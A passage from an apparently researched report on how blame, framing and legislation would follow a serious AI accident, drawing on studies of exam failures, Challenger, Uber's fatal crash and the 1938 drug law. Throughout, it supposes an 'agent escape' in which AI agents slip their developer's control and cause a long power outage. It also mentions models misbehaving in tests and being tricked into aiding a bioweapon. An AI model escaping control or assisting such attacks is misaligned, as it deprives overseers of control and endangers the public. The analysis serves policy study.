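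Delegation and fixed procedures deflect blame only if they are already in place, so once newspapers are looking for a culprit, officials have to rely mostly on presentation. In *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007) expected officials first to deny that there was a problem, then to admit the problem but not their responsibility, and finally to admit both. The researchers tested this by classifying officials' responses to two failures of British school examinations over about 100 days of coverage in half a dozen newspapers. In Scotland in 2000, 16,748 candidates had missing or incomplete results, and in England in 2002, critics accused the heads of the exam boards of moving grade boundaries.

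Ministers took two to three weeks to admit both the problem and their responsibility. Otherwise, officials followed the predicted sequence only loosely. They did not simply begin with denial, and new rounds of blame followed resignations that might have been expected to end it. Having a separate exams regulator did not protect the English education secretary, Estelle Morris, who resigned within a month of its chairman's departure, although she had other troubles too. After the agent escape, nobody could deny the power was off, so officials would probably start by admitting the problem but denying responsibility for it.

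These quarrels can do some good. In his review of Hood's book, Brendan Boerbaitz describes Hood's argument that trading accusations teaches the public how institutions work. A dispute between an AI developer and a power company might likewise reveal records that neither would have published voluntarily. Boerbaitz objects that motives are hard to determine, because an official who hands a decision to experts may be avoiding blame or may simply want a better decision.

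### Framing contests

Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2009), in *Crisis exploitation*, call the wider struggle a framing contest, in which people compete to establish what happened, how serious it was, who is to blame and what should follow. Some present the event as an unfortunate accident that calls for no change, some as a threat to existing arrangements that deserve defending, and others as proof that those arrangements have failed. They also disagree about whether the cause was within the government's control. Both careers and policies are at stake, and a minister may resign while the policy survives.

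Boin and his co-authors drew on 15 crises. They suggest that leaders do better when the cause seems to lie outside the government, when they have not been in office for long, and when experts rather than politicians run the inquiry. Fifteen very different crises are too few to show how much each factor matters.

The table applies their approach to the agent escape. Its entries are inferences about what each party would gain or lose if the public accepted a given account.

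| Account of the accident | Government | Opposition | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have foreseen it | Escapes most blame | Gains little | Escapes most blame and perhaps some damages |
| A foreign state was behind it | Can ask for unity | Risks looking disloyal if it criticises | Becomes a victim |
| One engineer made a mistake | Needs no new policy | Gains little | Loses an employee but keeps its product |
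| The developer ignored warnings | Looks better, unless regulators had seen the warnings | Can ask why nobody stopped the company | Faces lawsuits and new laws |
| Ministers failed to regulate | Loses most | Gains most | Shares the blame but may face stricter rules |

At first the government and the developer would both benefit if people thought the accident was unforeseeable. If somebody published an internal warning, it would then be in ministers' interest to blame the company, and in the company's interest to reveal what it had told ministers. The opposition could not easily exploit this if it had voted against regulating AI when it was in power.

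### What voters punish and reward

Both party loyalty and knowledge of officials' jobs affect whom voters blame. *Attributing Blame* (Malhotra and Kuo, 2008) asked people to rank seven officials by how much each deserved blame for the deaths and damage in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Some people saw the officials' parties, some saw their job titles and some saw both. According to START, the sample was 397 American adults, who took part online in May 2006. People who saw the parties tended to blame officials from the opposing party, while those who saw the job titles made more principled judgements. *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System* (Malhotra, 2008) also reported an experiment, which found that this kind of information moved Republicans and Democrats in the same direction.

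This is mildly encouraging, but the people in these experiments were judging familiar offices. Most Americans have some idea of what a mayor or a president should do in a flood, but hardly anyone could say which official is responsible for the conduct of AI agents, and in many countries no single official is. As a result, people would probably rely more on party loyalty when deciding whom to blame for an AI accident.

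Voters also appear to reward politicians for disaster relief rather than for prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, across 3,141 American counties. They compared changes in each county's vote with federal disaster spending there in the three years before the election. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person won the president's party about 0.77 percentage points more of the county's vote. Using average national spending, they separately estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness won no detectable votes, although they estimate that each dollar of it saves about $15 in future damage. Even relief seemed to win votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals.

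The federal government has spent accordingly. Between 1985 and 2010, 3 per cent of its disaster spending went to preparedness and 97 per cent to relief, according to WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021).

Voters may still support prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69 per cent would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20 per cent would do the opposite. Respondents also favoured imaginary candidates who had spent more on prevention. They gave up nothing by answering this way and were not a random sample, but Gilens and his colleagues also found that real ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. Healy and Malhotra measured votes rather than opinions, so both studies could be right. Voters may value prevention without noticing when a government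 pays for it, since the news doesn't report floods that were prevented. A government that had paid for good AI safeguards would therefore get little credit unless it told people about them.

Voters' gratitude for disaster relief can last beyond the next election. In August 2002 the river Elbe flooded parts of Germany, a month before a vote that Chancellor Gerhard Schröder was widely expected to lose. His government sent about 45,000 soldiers and created a relief fund of €7.1 billion, and many victims had received money by polling day. His coalition won narrowly. Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011), in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude*, compared how the vote changed in flooded and unflooded districts, 299 in all. They estimate that the government's response gained Schröder's Social Democrats 7 percentage points in the flooded districts. About a quarter of that gain remained in 2005, and they could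 detect none of it in 2009. They regard these figures as an upper limit, because governments seldom provide so much help so soon before an election.

Leaders would probably have less opportunity to win support by responding to an AI accident than Schröder had after the Elbe flood. Everyone agreed that rain had caused the flood, whereas responsibility for an AI accident could be disputed. In Brazil, where people are unusually unsure who is responsible for disasters, *Money Isn't Everything* reports that receiving aid after extreme weather did little to increase people's trust in politicians or change how they intended to vote.

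### Rallies behind leaders

Some crises suddenly make leaders more popular, which political scientists call a rally. In Gallup's polls, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51 per cent just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 86 per cent a few days later, and took about two years to fall back. John Mueller, who described the effect in 1970, thought that a rally required a sudden, dramatic international event that directly involved the president. Richard Brody later stressed the opposition's behaviour. In his account, when opposition leaders stop criticising the government, voters hear little except support for it, and the rally ends once the criticism resumes.

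A storm can have a similar effect. Sheagley, Chen and Farhart (2015) cite a poll in which 78 per cent of respondents approved of President Barack Obama's response to Hurricane Sandy, a week before the 2012 election.

A government can also lose the rally in public support that follows an attack if it blames the wrong group. On 11 March 2004, three days before a general election, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The Spanish government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA and kept doing so as evidence mounted against Islamist extremists. It lost the election, though the false accusation was probably not the only reason, since many Spaniards had also opposed the government's support for the war in Iraq.

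If these cases are a guide, the open-weight attack would be the most likely of the four example accidents to produce a rally, because people could unite against the criminals. The market cascade would have no enemy, so the opposition would have little reason to hold back criticism.

### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, its human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where investigators stressed errors by the operators, even though the control panel had misled them about whether a valve was closed. Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often operators are unfairly blamed.

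The best-known example since then is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the software failed. Police concluded that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone.

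The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the software was driving, and had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and supervision among the contributing factors.

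In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 prosecutors in another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez was partly to blame, because an attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber had chosen to rely on one person to do that for hours. Only Vasquez faced criminal punishment, so if she served as a crumple zone, she protected Uber mainly from prosecution. The company's business still suffered. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, suspended its tests for months and left Arizona. It gave up its self-driving unit in 2020, though the unit was also losing a lot of money.

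The officer in the targeting error would be in a similar position. Both the army and the contractor would benefit from saying, truthfully, that a human had approved the strike. Investigators would also need to ask whether the officer had enough time and information to disagree with the machine. In the agent escape, the person in this position might be a junior engineer who dismissed an alarm at three in the morning after a hundred false ones.

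### Blaming the machine

Experiments partly support Elish. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. Awad and his colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that leaving safety standards to juries would be unwise.

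Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022), in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, found a bias in the other direction. People judged the automation and its makers more harshly than the human when one or the other had caused a crash. The findings can be reconciled because Awad's result depends on a human also having made a mistake. A company accused of building a faulty system therefore has reason to look for an operator's mistake. One would be easier to find in the targeting error than in the market cascade, where most trades happen too quickly for anyone to approve them.

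People who blame one AI system may also lose faith in others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments in which 3,724 participants read about mistakes in government services, such as the allocation of benefits. Reading about one algorithm's mistake led people to expect failure from another algorithm more readily than reading about one official's mistake led them to expect failure from another official. Longoni and her colleagues attribute this to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are.

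A later test gave a more mixed result. In *The AI Double Standard* (2025), Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis described an assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that behaved immorally. In the first experiment, with 720 participants, people thought worse of other assistants too, about equally in both cases. In the second, with 684 participants, the researchers gave the assistant a name. People still thought worse of other AIs after a chatbot behaved immorally, but they no longer thought worse of other humans after a human did.

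All these participants were reading short stories about strangers, usually online, and nobody knows how long their opinions lasted. But the results are consistent with the share prices of chemical companies after Bhopal, when investors treated one firm's accident as news about the whole industry. Generalising from one AI product to another is also more reasonable than generalising from one person to another, because two products may run on the same model and share its faults.

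### Support for retaliation

If the culprit seemed to be foreign, some voters would want revenge. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed 2,028 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel television news reports of either cyberattacks or conventional terrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. The cyberattacks produced strong support for military retaliation only when they killed people, and they did so by making viewers angry.

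Anger also matters after other kinds of terrorism. *Terrified or Enraged* describes an American experiment with 5,499 people, which varied the news they saw and the emotion it encouraged. Anger was the main response, and making people angrier increased their support for retaliation. Anger was also the main emotion in social media posts after sixteen real attacks in the United States.

People are more restrained when they don't know who the attacker is. In a survey experiment in three countries, *Public Opinion & Cyber-Terrorism* found that the public did not call an attack "cyber-terrorism" if the culprits were unknown or a hacker collective. This suggests that the public's reaction would change a great deal once an official named a country as the culprit.

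None of these experiments involved AI agents acting on their own, so applying them to the example accidents is an inference. A week without electricity would almost certainly kill some people, and disabled hospital networks might too. Shandler and his colleagues found a difference between lethal and harmless attacks, and both accidents could fall on the lethal side. A government that suspected a foreign state would then face public pressure to act before it had good evidence. Participants in an experiment go home after a few minutes, so a government would have more time to change an angry public's mind. As the Madrid case shows, though, it may use that time to defend a mistake.

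### The hospital attack

Something like the open-weight attack has already happened without AI. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health trusts. The accusations that followed each had some truth in them. The British and American governments blamed North Korea, which denied it. Microsoft, whose software had the flaw that WannaCry exploited, criticised the American government for stockpiling such flaws, because the attackers had used a tool stolen from the National Security Agency. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, and Britain's National Audit Office found that health organisations could have protected themselves with fairly simple measures.

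An open-weight model would add several suspects. The criminals would be the most guilty, but they might be unknown or live in a country that refused to hand them over. People could then blame that country for sheltering them. Someone else might have removed the model's safeguards and posted the altered files, and could say they did it for research. The website that distributed them could say that it hosts millions of files and cannot inspect each one.

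The developer would be an attractive target for blame because it would be easy to identify and perhaps have a lot of money. It could reply that the criminals had misused a general-purpose tool, that closed models can also help hackers, and that defenders use open models to find weaknesses. Its critics would answer that a company that cannot recall a product should test it more carefully before release. The strength of their case would depend partly on whether the developer's own tests had shown that the model could attack a hospital, and on how much the model had added to what the criminals could have done without it. The public might not see that evidence for months.

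Patients would then ask why the hospital that was attacked had not repaired a known flaw, and its managers would blame the software supplier or the ministers who had refused them money for new computers. Ministers would do better politically to talk about the criminals, or about a foreign developer if there was one. The hospital's head of computer security could not shift attention to others in this way and would be easy to find and dismiss. He or she would probably lose the job before anyone had identified the attackers.

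## Would the accident be recognised as a warning?

Most people would probably see a serious AI accident as a warning, but they would disagree about what it was a warning of. Those who already feared advanced AI would expect something worse to follow. Others would blame a faulty product, a careless customer or weak defences. Smaller events are easier to misread, because people often take a lucky escape as evidence that they are safe. Harm that grows gradually may never strike anyone as a warning.

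### Lucky escapes

When an organisation narrowly avoids a disaster, the reason may be that its systems are sound or that it was lucky. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations tend to treat near misses as successes. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the fictional manager of an unmanned space mission, who made the same questionable decisions in every version of the story. Some participants read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that a fault appeared but luck saved the mission. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and clearly above the one whose mission failed.

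In a second set of experiments, participants decided whether to drive a rover on Mars through bad weather. Everybody saw the same data on failures, but Dillon and Tinsley told only one group that the rover had already come through such weather undamaged. That group was more willing to drive. Its members felt safer, though they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely.

Some reassurance after harmless failures can be reasonable. Suppose a regulator thinks a certain kind of AI failure leads to disaster either 1 per cent or 20 per cent of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. Three harmless failures in a row have a 97 per cent chance of happening at the lower rate and a 51 per cent chance at the higher one. After three such failures, the regulator should therefore cut the probability of the higher rate from 50 to about 35 per cent, which is still far too high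 to ignore. If the regulator then learns that the third failure stopped only because an engineer happened to be at her desk, it should be more worried than before. The rover's drivers had less excuse for feeling safer, because they already knew the odds.

How people describe a near miss also affects how they respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, although the situations were imagined and participants had little at stake. After an AI near miss, the developer would probably say that its safeguards had worked, and its critics that they had nearly failed. Both could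 be telling the truth, but the developer's account would encourage more risk-taking and the critics' account more precaution.

### Challenger and Columbia

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how engineers came to accept a growing danger, a process she calls the "normalization of deviance". People notice that something departs from their own standards, nothing terrible happens, and they gradually come to see the departure as normal.

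The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings should have contained it. The design assumed that the seals would not be damaged, but engineers found some damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it and decided that the joint still had a margin of safety, and the flights continued. Later they compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted, so they came to tolerate more.

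The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's executives overruled the engineers. The presidential commission on the accident later found seal damage on all four earlier flights with joints at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. People had missed this pattern partly because they had compared only the flights with damage.

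Vaughan argues that the managers mostly followed NASA's rules, so replacing them with more honest people would not have solved the problem. She rejects the popular explanation that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

NASA redesigned the joint, but seventeen years after Challenger it lost another shuttle in a similar way. A piece of foam from Columbia's fuel tank struck its left wing during launch on 16 January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing seven people. Shuttle fuel tanks were not supposed to shed any foam, but investigators found that they had done so on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions with usable images, and staff had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. NASA had learned from Challenger that its seals were dangerous, but it still had the habit of accepting small departures from its own standards.

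Normalisation of deviance is much easier to identify after a disaster than before. Every complicated machine behaves oddly at times, and managers could not operate a fleet if they grounded it after every anomaly. Vaughan's cases also cannot show how often people were right to accept an anomaly. AI developers have the same difficulty because their models misbehave so often in tests that another case can look routine. OpenAI missed signs of trouble in May 2026.

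### The dispute over warning shots

People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether a visible accident would help their cause. Some expect it to persuade people whom arguments have not. They have good reasons, since many people distrust long theoretical arguments but would take the risk seriously after a week without electricity. An accident would also show people that others were worried, so a privately worried politician could speak up without looking eccentric. Specialists' warnings about al-Qaeda had changed little at American airports before September 2001, but Congress created a federal agency to run airport security within two months of the attacks.

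Others think that a disaster warns only people who already have a way to interpret it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of frontier AI, take roughly this view in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They most fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which they think would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to react. A limited accident would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and AI companies could say that it had nothing to do with superintelligence.

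AI companies could even use the accident as a reason to develop AI faster. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if a terrorist made a biological weapon with an AI model's help, the companies might say they had to hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick.

Each of the four example accidents would allow this kind of disagreement. The entries below are inferences about what each camp might say.

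| Accident | Moral for people who want to slow AI down | Moral for people who want to press on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent escape | Developers cannot control what they build | Defensive agents must be ready to hunt down runaway ones |
| Open-weight attack | Nobody should release such models | Hospitals need AI that finds weaknesses first |
| Market cascade | Machines should not run markets | Regulators need faster AI to watch the traders |
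| Targeting error | Armies should stop using AI to choose targets | Better AI would have caught the outdated record |

Some of the lessons in the last column are sensible. A hospital, for example, would be safer if it found its weaknesses before criminals did. But a country could adopt every measure in that column without making the next generation of models any easier to control.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies could learn much from an accident even if they wanted to. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the fire's probable causes because they understood every part of the spacecraft. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

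Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their main historical example. Biosecurity experts had warned for years that a dangerous virus might escape from a laboratory. The pandemic killed millions of people, and scientists still dispute whether it began with such an escape. Yet governments did not agree to ban even the riskiest research, which makes viruses more contagious or deadly. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

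An earlier episode fits their pessimism less well. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and a dangerous flu virus, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storage room, though nobody died. That October the US government paused funding for some research of the same risky kind until 2017. Scientists had been arguing over such experiments since 2011, so officials already had an explanation of the danger and a proposed remedy. In this field, a few near misses led the US to restrict research sooner than a pandemic did. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that the size of the harm may matter less than whether people already agree on what it means.

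The response to 11 September supports both sides. It shows that a shock can produce enormous changes quickly, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that one of these was the overthrow of Iraq's government, which was largely unconnected with the attacks. Some American officials had already wanted to overthrow it. A crude AI system's mistake might lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough politicians already wanted one, or to an attack on a foreign rival if they wanted that instead.

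A serious accident would probably get people's attention, as the optimists expect. But the pessimists have the better argument about what happens next, because people can recognise a problem without knowing which remedy to choose.

### What would change sceptics' minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. Participants read about the issue, debated it and estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10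 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

They also estimated what the risk would be if certain events happened by 2030. One was an AI disaster that killed more than 10,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage within three days. Another was a pair of disasters no more than three years apart, in which the first killed at least 10,000 people or did $1 billion of damage and the second was ten times as bad. A third was that AI played a part in at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks and a security breach killed or injured at least 100 people.

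| If this happened by 2030 | Median sceptic's estimate | Median worried participant's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate, with no such assumption | 0.10% | 25% |
| One AI disaster | 0.25% | 32% |
| Two disasters, after about 10 minutes' thought | 0.32% | 37% |
| Two disasters, after about an hour's thought | 1.3% | 17% |
| Costly AI cyberattacks | 0.12% | 21% |

One disaster of a scale few countries have ever experienced would thus leave the median sceptic 99.75 per cent confident that AI would not end civilisation this century. The change is larger in relative terms. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk would be two and a half times as high after one disaster and, with an hour's thought, thirteen times as high after two.

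Part of the reason is that 10,000 deaths are far from extinction, and many sceptics thought it extremely hard to kill everyone. Another likely reason is that they expected society to respond. One of them compared humanity to an immune system and wrote that for a higher forecast "it's not sufficient that an AI does something bad". On this view, an accident suggests that AI is more dangerous but also makes new safeguards more likely, so its effects on the forecast partly cancel out. This would explain why a second, larger disaster mattered more. Rosenberg and colleagues note that it would show the sceptics had been wrong about both how dangerous AI was and how well people could control it.

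This reasoning depends on people being alarmed enough to respond, but the sceptics did not expect to become much more alarmed themselves. People can still support strict rules without believing that extinction is likely. One sceptic thought that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. The sceptics' estimates of the risk are therefore a poor guide to how they would vote after an accident.

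These estimates are also fragile. The worried group's median for two disasters fell from 37 to 17 per cent when its members had an hour to think instead of ten minutes, and individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 per cent. The study involved only 22 people, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023.

People may also misjudge what would change their minds. Worried participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates. Yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because politicians and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. This is evidence against the strictest form of the pessimists' view, since a new product drew that attention without a disaster.

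### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

AI-assisted hacking is already doing harm, and it has grown quickly without a defining event. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 notifications of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least seven times the earlier daily rate, and many of the breaches probably involved AI.

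None of these attacks has become for AI what Chernobyl was for nuclear power. Each victim sees its own breach, so only an agency that collects reports can see the increase. People may also start to judge each bad month against the previous one, as happened with the shuttle's seals. This lack of alarm would not have surprised the forecasters of 2023. Even the far worse cyberattacks in their study, with at least 100 people dead or injured, barely changed the median sceptic's estimate, and the median worried participant gave the same estimate whether or not they happened.

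The British agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is useful advice for a company with outdated software, but it presents the attacks as a lesson about security and gives most people little reason to ask what the next models will be able to do. If the open-weight attack happened after several more months like these, many people might see it as just another hospital hack, at least until patients began to die.

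## When do disasters lead to new laws?

Disasters lead to new laws less often than the famous cases suggest. They are most likely to do so when someone has already drafted a bill and its opponents find it embarrassing to keep blocking it. After a serious AI accident, legislators would almost certainly introduce many bills. Which of them became law, if any, would depend at least as much on existing proposals and majorities as on the scale of the harm.

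### Windows, events and attention

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the best-known theory of when governments act, after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. As Birkland (2019) explains in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently of one another. The problem stream consists of conditions that people want the government to fix. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists may refine for years before others take an interest. The politics stream consists of the public mood, election results and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is the short period when the three streams meet. During it, "policy entrepreneurs", people with a favourite proposal, hurry to present it as a solution to the current problem.

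If Kingdon is right, a disaster should lead to hearings but no major law when no proposal is ready or the majority is hostile. The laws that do pass should consist mostly of old ideas. If legislatures regularly invented important measures after disasters, that would be evidence against his theory. The theory is hard to test fairly, because researchers usually identify a policy window only after a law has passed. For a fair test, someone would have to write down before the disaster which proposals were ready and who would vote for them.

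Birkland's own theory covers one way a window can open, which is through a potential focusing event. He defines this as an event that is rare and harmful, concentrated in one place or community, and known to officials and the public at the same moment. He looks for its effects on official attention over the next two years. During that time, groups that want change name the event, while their opponents try to speak more generally. He found this pattern after the Exxon Valdez spill. Environmental groups testified to Congress more often than before and were more likely to name specific spills, while oil companies testified less and discussed oil spills in general. After Three Mile Island, where nobody could see any damage, the nuclear industry testified readily and argued that the plant's backup systems had worked.

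Birkland once thought that focusing events also made the causes of a problem clearer, but he now calls that view incomplete at best. After the shootings at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, lax parents and a lack of money for school programmes. Congress chose harsher penalties and money for school security, largely because it had the power to enact those. Birkland also concedes that his theory is "entirely retrodictive", since nobody can tell how much attention an event will focus until afterwards. Researchers can also credit an event with changes already under way. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones date the collapse of political support for American nuclear power to 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people believe ended the industry's growth.

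In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described five stages of public attention to a problem. At first only experts worry about it. Then the public discovers it with alarm and expects a quick solution. People gradually realise what a solution would cost and who would have to make sacrifices. Their interest declines, and after that the problem gets only occasional attention. Downs added that the agencies a government creates during the second stage usually outlive the public's enthusiasm. On his account, opponents of a law should gain from delay.

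Public opinion can seem to go through such a cycle without anybody changing their mind. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) studied 3.8 million Twitter posts from the two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The discussion grew more critical mainly because sceptics joined it late, not because early enthusiasts soured on ChatGPT. Downs's cycle would also be a poor guide if important laws often passed while the public was paying little attention, as one did in 1938.

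### The Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings

In the early 1930s the main American drug law dated from 1906 and did not require companies to test whether a new drug was safe before selling it. Rexford Tugwell, an official in the Department of Agriculture, organised a group to write a stronger law, and Royal Copeland, a physician and senator from New York, introduced the bill on 12 June 1933. The fullest account is *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* by Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the original bill and calls himself "a biased judge".

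Manufacturers of patent medicines said the bill would take away Americans' right to treat themselves. Newspapers and magazines mostly ignored the bill because they feared losing advertising revenue. The New York Times seems to have put it on the front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not legally spend money lobbying Congress, so it put together an exhibition of dangerous and useless products that the existing law could not stop. A columnist named the exhibition the "Chamber of Horrors".

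Three disputes held up the bill. Drug makers wanted to limit how many shipments of a mislabelled product the FDA could seize at once. The Federal Trade Commission wanted to keep control of advertising. Apple growers, whose fruit carried traces of lead and arsenic from insecticides, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's safety limits. The Senate passed a weakened bill in May 1935. In June 1936 the House of Representatives rejected a compromise on advertising by 190 votes to 70, and the bill died. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, but the House had still not acted on it by autumn.

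In the summer of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, decided to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new and effective treatment for streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a deadly poison used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, and began shipping it as Elixir Sulfanilamide in early September. On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association that patients were dying.

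*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes the search that followed. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to it. They checked thousands of sales slips and questioned the company's 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after the Texas authorities jailed him. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. According to *Elixirs, diluents* (1995), 105 patients died. Many were children with sore throats.

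The FDA had been able to seize the medicine only because of its name. The label was false because "elixir" implied that the mixture contained alcohol, and it had none. Massengill would have broken no law if it had called the medicine a "solution". Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, had been pressing for a new law for years, and he now told the public that his agency had been forced to rely on a "technical and trivial charge". Both houses of Congress asked for an official report. According to *Drugs that will take little lives*, published by the British doctors' defence organisation MDDUS, the report presented the deaths as avoidable and led to a redrafting of the stalled bill.

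The main addition was a clause requiring companies to satisfy the government that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Senate passed Copeland's separate version without debate in May 1938. The House added a similar clause, by Representative Virgil Chapman, to the main bill, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed the bill on 25 June.

Kingdon's theory fits most of this, since there was a vivid problem, a bill five years in the making and a group of officials ready to connect them. But the most important clause, which required approval before sale, was new. Cavers thinks the poisonings could quite possibly have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier bills, because none of them included this requirement. Legislators therefore learned from the disaster as well as using it to pass what they already wanted.

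The deaths did much less to overcome the older disputes. In March 1938 Congress left advertising with the Federal Trade Commission. In June the House passed the apple growers' provision on judges, and negotiators from the two chambers weakened it only at the last minute. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crises weaken vetoes, but in 1938 this effect was mostly limited to the issue the disaster had raised, untested drugs. Some law might have passed without the disaster. Cavers writes that over the five years there was seldom reason to doubt that one would. The poisonings probably influenced what the law contained more than whether it passed.

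The deaths seem to have helped the bill pass mainly by strengthening a small number of officials, legislators and women's organisations in a debate that most Americans were not following. The public knew about the poisonings, because newspapers and radio stations had warned people about the medicine, but it knew much less about the bill. Five months after the law passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of it. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) describes a different account, common among scholars of regulation, in which a shocking event arouses the public and the outcry forces politicians to act.

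In the early 1960s, the new clause allowed the FDA to keep thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market. The birth defects in Europe then helped another pending drug bill pass Congress. The bill is best known for requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety.

### Counting disasters and laws

A case like this shows how a disaster can change a law, but not how often that happens. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, looked for a general pattern in 85 countries. Governments had rated their own progress on 22 activities that reduce disaster risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the change in each country's average rating between 2007–11 and 2011–15 with the number of floods, storms, earthquakes and other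 hazards it had suffered in 2007–11, and with the deaths, people affected and economic losses. Since some countries have many disasters every year, they measured each country against its own long-term average.

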